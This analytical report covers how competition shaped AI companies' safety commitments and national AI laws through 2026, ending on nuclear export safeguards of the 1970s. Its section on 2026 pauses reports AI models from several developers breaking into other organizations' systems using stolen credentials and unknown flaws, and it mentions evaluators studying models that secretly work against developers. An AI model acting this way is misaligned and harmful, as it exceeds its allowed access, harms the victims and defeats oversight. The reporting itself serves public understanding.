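Anthropic calls its problem one of collective action. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

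Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It loosened its promise because it expected that a careless rival would force it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Anthropic's announcement gives other reasons for changing its policy. Anthropic had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly on safety, and some of the old policy's measures might be impossible for one company to carry out alone. RAND describes its highest security level for model weights, meant to stop the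 most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

These difficulties would matter less without competition. A company with no rivals could wait until security improved or the laboratory results came in. With rivals close behind, a company that waits could lose its lead, so it has a reason to weaken its promise when a measure proves difficult. Anthropic says that it met its third safety level alone and at reasonable cost, which suggests that competition does the most damage to the expensive measures still to come.

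Critics mostly worried about trust. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against future temptation. A company's promise can make rivals more willing to be careful only if they expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. Anthropic gave up the pledge before a rival had tested it, which made its next promise less likely to persuade rivals to be careful.

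The research organization GovAI, whose first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any protective measure already in place. The company also added regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and published safety goals against which it grades itself. The change therefore weakened a promise about future models without making the existing ones less safe.

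Smaller revisions are harder to attribute to competition. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the level's security standard must protect against. It reasoned that misuse by a model's many users was a greater danger than theft by the few employees capable of it. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the revision, AI tools that greatly speed up research do not cross the threshold if other factors keep the overall rate of progress constant.

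Anthropic gave a plausible technical reason for each of the three changes, but all three also made the policy easier to satisfy. Outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the company's decisions, which is a problem with any standard that a company both writes and applies to itself.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the summer of 2026 several developers found that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its AI had attacked Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta's Muse model hacked a company after a misconfigured security test gave it internet access. Google disclosed three break-ins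 by Gemini, but only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models intended for release, while it secured its research environments and expanded its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta's behavior. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but said the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to do either. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, still without such an agreement.

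A month later OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the new model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. Releasing the model might have helped OpenAI stay ahead, but customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions, and another attack would have brought more legal trouble. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". Because OpenAI had both safety and self-interested reasons to halt the release, the case doesn't show which it would put first if they conflicted.

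Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It moved its next flagship model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers and users intend) before it trained a more capable model. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

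The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, and that its new products kept arriving on schedule. The prospectus is still useful evidence. Anthropic warned investors there that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Companies have much less reason to exaggerate such sacrifices in a prospectus than in an essay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

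A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass human abilities. Their proposal concerned the future of the industry and did not match Anthropic's delay. Restraint in 2026 mostly meant companies slowing down separately, for their own reasons and for weeks at a time. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's later delay show that a company can give up some time without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but neither was long enough to show whether the company would accept losing its position.

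### Outside evaluators as a test of imitation

Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, the first step in Amodei's September plan. This promise is a better test of whether rivals copy good practice. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on September 12, the day the plan appeared. Carrying out the promise proved harder for both companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. In October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received office space, company computers and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally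 privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

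In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

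Within about two months, a rival had copied the practice in a weaker form. This partly supports the idea of a race to the top, because evaluators now work inside both companies. But competition for customers or staff may not be the only cause. OpenAI described its program as part of its commitments under a White House accord on AI, and announced it at about the time California sued.

Amodei's main evidence for a race to the top comes from Anthropic's recruits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suggests this evidence could be misleading, because applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic and so give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits value it. The evidence about customers is weaker still, since Amodei says only that they sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic's share price is little evidence of how investors judged its delay.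 The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", called for coordination on the speed of AI development, partly to allow time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". One response, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, called this reasonable but vague and suggested more specific uses for the extra time, including better methods for seeing how models work internally and a well-funded group of independent auditors with practice in overseeing AI companies. Amodei's essay in September turned the general call into a plan, and he added proposals for a law in November.

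The November essay gives a small example of what pacing might involve. Anthropic has promised to keep each new frontier model out of its capability research for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security work, and the blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. It had dismissed an earlier Anthropic offer, to slow down if every rival did, as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

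Mowshowitz objects that the safety standards Anthropic aims for in its "race to the top" are still far too low, and that leading this race also speeds up the race to superintelligence, as Amodei admits. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everybody. The question matters because only some of Amodei's reasons depend on what rivals do, since he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

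Even companies that want to slow down together may not be free to do so. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could be such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. A society of professional engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because competitors may not justify an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. People who want AI companies to agree on a slower pace make much the same argument as the engineers did.

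Each company may legally delay its own models, and shared technical standards generally carry less legal risk than an agreement to hold back products. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that would set standards and test frontier models across the industry, and Siegler reports that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Congress could also remove the legal obstacle to such an agreement by requiring all companies to move at the same pace. Amodei prefers legislation partly because he sees no other way to make all companies comply.

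### How much competition explains

Competition is probably the main reason OpenAI wrote its clause about rivals and Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause. Both companies say that a careful developer might have to respond to a careless one, and neither change would make much sense without rivals. Their statements are not conclusive, since a company that wanted looser promises for other reasons would still prefer to blame its competitors. Every leading AI company also has rivals, so these two can't be compared with one that faces no competition.

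The size of a company's lead seems to matter, as the models predict. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. A company that far ahead has time to wait, and Anthropic's written policy reflects this. The company promises to delay while it is ahead but refuses to promise the same in a close race.

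Competition explains much less of what happened after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed down even though its rivals had not agreed to do the same, and it later gave up a planned release. Accidents, public anger and the threat of lawsuits can evidently outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a few weeks. These pressures may be weaker once people forget the accident, or if the next dangerous model causes no visible trouble until after its release.

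Law also influences these policies, and it may counter the pressure of competition. OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic also publishes a separate document for such requirements, so it can't escape them just by revising its own policy. Mowshowitz takes the separate document as a warning that a company may write one account of its safety work for the regulator and follow another. How far a legal requirement limits leveling-down therefore depends on what the law requires and on whether anyone checks companies' practices as well as their documents.

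## How competition has affected national AI laws

Governments, like companies, consider their competitors when they write AI laws. European officials worry that strict rules will leave Europe with few AI companies, while American officials worry that a rival with lighter rules will overtake the United States. Governments have long had similar worries about their pollution, labor and tax rules, and researchers have measured how often those worries led governments to lower their standards.

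### What governments did in other fields

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel, who named the California effect, compared trade agreements and disputes in Europe and North America. He concluded that freer trade had on balance strengthened environmental rules, though he found counterexamples. His strongest example was car exhaust. US national limits later moved toward California's. German carmakers already built cleaner cars for the American market, so they had a reason to support strict European limits that their French and Italian rivals did not yet meet.

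Vogel's case studies show how this can happen but not how often. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012), Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer found that countries exporting more cars and parts to markets with strict exhaust limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. There is less evidence for other products.

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, points out that it fails when producers can easily sell a different version in each market. AI companies can often do so. In 2024 Meta withheld a new Llama model from the European Union because it considered the rules there unpredictable. But a company trains and tests a model only once, so rules on training and testing are harder to confine to one market than rules on a finished service.

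Studies of American pollution rules found that states respond to one another's policies, but did not find a race to the bottom. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) compared companies' costs of complying with pollution rules in 48 states from 1977 to 1994. States tightened their rules when neighbors with strict rules did, and changed little in response to lax neighbors. David Konisky (2007) studied how states enforced three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. A state's enforcement rose and fell with that of the states it competed with for investment, whereas a race to the bottom would have produced mainly falls.

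Davies and Vadlamannati studied labor standards in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that countries competed mainly through weak enforcement. Competition lowered standards most in countries where they were already weak.

The best evidence of a race comes from corporate tax. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their tax rates by one percentage point on average, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. This happened only among countries that let capital move freely, which suggests that they were competing for investment and not just copying a fashionable policy.

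A company that moves its profits to a country with lower taxes saves money immediately. A developer that moves to escape an AI safety law gains much less if the law applies to everyone who sells in the market, wherever they are based. This evidence suggests that governments will be more tempted to enforce AI laws less strictly than to repeal them. But the research is about governments competing for investment, so it is weaker evidence about governments that believe they are racing for military power.

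### What the European Union delayed, weakened and added

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include all frontier models. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

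Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, now begin on December 2, 2027. Duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, begin on August 2, 2028, instead of in August 2027. Companies that were already selling systems that generate text, images or sound also got four more months, until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output.

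The delay could leave some high-risk systems outside the Act even after its duties begin. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on sale by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities are treated separately. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, although under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

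Other changes permanently weakened the rules. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission, which proposes EU laws, had wanted to remove the duty, but Parliament and the member states kept this weaker version. They also extended simpler paperwork and lower fines to companies with up to 750 employees. The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

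Some rules became stricter. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that Parliament added this ban to the Commission's proposal. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, also gained clearer powers to inspect companies and fine them over AI systems built on their own general-purpose models.

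Whether competition caused the delay is disputed. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. Without these, companies could not easily have shown that they complied. The preamble gives competitiveness as a reason for simplifying standards for companies covered by two sets of rules, but not as a reason for the new dates. This explanation is credible, since the standards were indeed behind schedule.

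But companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* describes the proposal as part of a package meant to simplify digital law, reduce the burden on companies and support innovation. Digital rights groups called the package a retreat under industry pressure.

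In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues, by contrast, that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She thinks that despite the talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness, the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provided more time. The final text supports her in one respect. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

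For frontier AI, the duties on general-purpose models matter more, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

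### The federal effort to override American states

The United States has weakened an AI safety rule in the name of competition. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. The reporting requirement had been modest, but no binding federal requirement replaced it.

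States were meanwhile writing their own AI laws, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump supported a single federal standard, writing that month that without one "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

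In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which opens by describing a race with adversaries that American companies can win only if they are free from cumbersome regulation. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law.

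Trump's argument depends on state rules slowing American developers enough to matter in a race with China. Industry groups do have evidence that there are many such rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

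Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable objection to 50 different rules for chatbots or hiring tools. It is weaker against laws on frontier models, because the main duties in those laws fall on a few very large companies.

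In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that under the accord each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't cover Chinese companies, so Trump evidently doesn't believe that every safety measure would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

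### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a safety report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

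New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The legislature first passed a stronger version in June 2025, which would have banned releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Critics attributed these changes to lobbying by AI companies. Hochul said the law would create a common benchmark with California, and it did raise New York's standard to California's level, but without the ban that would have gone further.

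Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and must tell workers and applicants when AI plays a part in decisions about them. A 2025 law bans companies from offering therapy by AI alone. These laws protect people from specific harms but do little about the dangers of frontier models.

California's law also lets developers choose how safe a model must be, but it requires them to publish safety plans and follow them. A company under competitive pressure could still publish a weaker plan, but it would risk a penalty if it quietly broke the plan it had published. This is a real gain if AI safety standards, like labor standards, tend to slip in practice before the written rules are weakened.

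State laws can also become weaker, as Colorado's did. Its 2024 AI Act was written to prevent discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending, but xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". When Polis signed the original law, he was worried about its effect on the state's technology industry. That concern may explain the change, but the lawsuits are at least as plausible a reason.

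### Congress since the November election

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Democrats won both houses in November, and the new members take their seats in January. The most advanced proposal on frontier safety is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would apply to developers above California's 10²⁶ threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that these developers would have to report incidents, continually assess their models' safety and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or in-house use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

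The dispute is over what would happen to state laws. An earlier draft by the two lawmakers would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, making the federal law a common minimum standard within one country.

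Schruers' group wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, which a federal minimum would not provide. EPIC's director wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan might go ahead without him. It also reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. But Trump will still be president in January and could veto a bill that left stronger state laws in place.

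### China's rules for AI services and for frontier models

Fear of losing to China is a weaker argument against regulation because Chinese developers also face strict rules when they offer services to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and keep illegal content out of its output. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under official guidance on these assessments, companies should test a service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and make sure that it refuses at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. American federal law has no comparable approval process.

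Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Rules on services that imitate human personality or companionship took effect in July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their custom agents in response.

Many of these rules are intended for political control. Refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects does not by itself make a model less likely to help someone build a weapon or to escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also exempt research and in-house use that does not serve the public, which is where a frontier model may first become dangerous. California's law, by contrast, covers some in-house use.

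China's guidance on frontier risks is closer to what American safety advocates want, but it is voluntary. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 under the direction of the internet regulator, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI issued a more detailed framework in July 2025, with "red lines" that models should not cross. No Chinese law appears to require developers to follow either document. The claim that China has no comparable restrictions on AI is therefore wrong in general, but it is closer to the truth for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

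China also seems to have softened rules for the sake of growth. The April 2023 draft of its generative AI rules covered research as well as public services and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version exempted research, asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and gave more weight to innovation. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's rules look strict but that regulators enforce them leniently to help the industry. Officials did not attribute the changes to competition with the United States, and a weak economy might also explain them.

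### Which changes competition explains

The table sorts the changes by how they affected legal requirements. Competition counts as a documented reason for a change if the government cited it, and as an alleged reason if only critics, companies or scholars did.

| Change | Effect on requirements | Competition as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk duties postponed | Later, but some systems escape for good | Alleged; officials cite late standards |
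| EU: lighter staff-training duty and paperwork | Weaker | Partly documented, as lower costs and support for innovation |
| EU: ban on AI-made sexual abuse material | Stricter | No |
| US: Biden's reporting order revoked | Weaker | Documented |
| US: executive order against state laws | None yet by itself; aims to weaken them | Documented |
| US: White House accord | None in law | No |
| Colorado: AI Act replaced | Weaker | Alleged; lawsuits were also pending |
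| California: SB 53 | Stricter | No |
| New York: RAISE Act | Stricter, though weaker than first passed | Alleged for the cuts |
| Illinois: hiring and therapy laws | Stricter | No |
| China: generative AI rules of 2023 | Stricter, though weaker than the draft | Alleged for the cuts |
| China: labeling and companion rules | Stricter | No |

Most legal requirements for frontier developers have become stricter since 2023, largely because there were almost none before. Competition has limited how strict new laws could be more than it has weakened existing ones. It may also have kept some bills from passing.

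In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, and would have made it easier to hold developers liable for catastrophes. OpenAI warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said his main reason was that it singled out models by their size rather than by how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement.

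A more modest bill, HB 286, failed in Utah in 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". At the time, the federal government was trying to remove state rules in order to beat China, so competition probably contributed to the bill's defeat even though Utah's lawmakers were not competing with anyone.

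## Nuclear exports: the suppliers' agreement on safeguards

In the 1970s several governments competed to sell nuclear reactors abroad. Some began to offer equipment that could also make material for bombs, because buyers who wanted it could otherwise go to a rival. The main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then agreed on common conditions of sale. Their agreement is one of the closest precedents for the framework people want for AI, because the suppliers stated in writing that they meant to restrain commercial competition.

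### From international ownership to inspection

The first American plan went much further. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority control every plant able to make dangerous amounts of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a nuclear bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Reactors can run on either product, so a country can build either kind of plant for peaceful reasons and later use it for weapons.

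Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes two conditions that the Soviet Union objected to. Baruch wanted members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto in these matters, and he wanted the United States to keep its bombs until it had a guarantee of safety. The Soviet Union refused. It was working on its own bomb and would have had to stop while the United States was still ahead.

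The United States never again proposed to put all such plants under one international owner. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower instead proposed an agency that would spread peaceful nuclear technology and inspect its use. This became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which some people now want to use as a model for an AI agency. Countries kept their own plants, promised to use them peacefully and let inspectors check that they did.

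The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. Members with nuclear weapons promise to work toward disarmament, and all members promise to share civilian technology. Exporters may sell nuclear material and specialized equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. A United Nations (2000) conference document points out that this condition matters for buyers outside the treaty, which may have no other obligation to accept safeguards.

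### How safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A state tells the IAEA how a plant works and how much nuclear material it holds, and keeps records of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors compare the records with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind so that they can tell whether anyone moved material between visits. For each period they calculate

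missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A result well above zero needs an explanation. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. It cannot punish a state that breaks the rules, but it can report the state to the Security Council.

The method works well at most power reactors, where the plutonium stays inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium flows through pipes in solution, and nobody can measure it exactly. An average new reactor produced 500 pounds (about 227 kg) of plutonium a year, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article by Senator Abraham Ribicoff preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement* (1976). A plant that reprocessed the fuel of eight such reactors would handle about 1,800 kg a year. A 1% measurement error would be 18 kg, enough for more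 than two bombs.

Ribicoff cited experts who thought that if enrichment and reprocessing plants spread, the IAEA could not detect a theft in time to stop the thief from making a bomb. Because of this risk, the United States objected to selling such plants even under safeguards.

### Fuel plants as a "sweetener"

The NPT did not forbid such sales, and its rule for exporters covered equipment but not technical know-how. A committee of exporters under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, drew up a "trigger list" of goods that a supplier should sell only under safeguards. France had not signed the treaty and stayed off the committee. Even before India's nuclear test, American officials feared that other suppliers would ignore the list if France could undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's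 Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

The United States had once dominated the reactor market, but President Ford's *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) put its share of reactor exports at less than half. The country had also weakened its own position in 1974, when its enrichment plants were fully booked and it stopped accepting new orders for fuel. This gave buyers a reason to want their own fuel plants, which West Germany and France could offer and the United States would not.

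In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. That spring, American diplomats had asked Bonn to delay the sale of those plants, though not of the reactors. They warned that other suppliers might come under commercial pressure to offer the same technology as a "sweetener". According to the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, West German officials answered that Brazil would not buy the reactors without the plants. Bandarra's *From Bonn with love* (2021) lists help for the West German nuclear industry as one of three motives for the deal, alongside a domestic political one. Brazil's own motive, according to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*, was that it had come to regard the United States as an unreliable source of fuel.

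France meanwhile arranged to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Neither Pakistan nor Brazil belonged to the NPT.

Officials said at the time that the terms of sale had become a way to compete. Ford recalled that in 1974 some suppliers, "in order to achieve competitive advantage", were prepared to accept conditions less rigorous than he thought prudent. In a speech quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told the UN General Assembly that September that nobody could still treat these sales as "a purely commercial competitive enterprise". Iran planned to buy six to eight American reactors in a program worth an estimated $6.8 billion, and Cleary recounts that American officials worried strict terms would drive the Shah to less scrupulous sellers.

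Ribicoff gave an example of how a supplier that held back could lose business. An American company had applied to export two reactors to South Africa, which was outside the NPT and had an uninspected enrichment plant. French and West German companies were competing for the order in the hope that Washington would block the sale, and a French group won the order. *International nuclear industry today*, a study from the same period, predicted that other suppliers would probably exploit a US embargo to sell more.

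Yet the disputed sales to Brazil and Pakistan both came with IAEA safeguards, which also covered any copies the buyers made of the plants. The State Department admitted in *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the Brazilian terms included many elements the United States had proposed. West Germany argued that these terms were stricter than any the suppliers were likely to agree on together. Competition mainly lowered a different standard, the older American practice of not selling such plants at all.

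### India's test and the London meetings

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, a form of water that helps some reactors run on natural uranium. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful.

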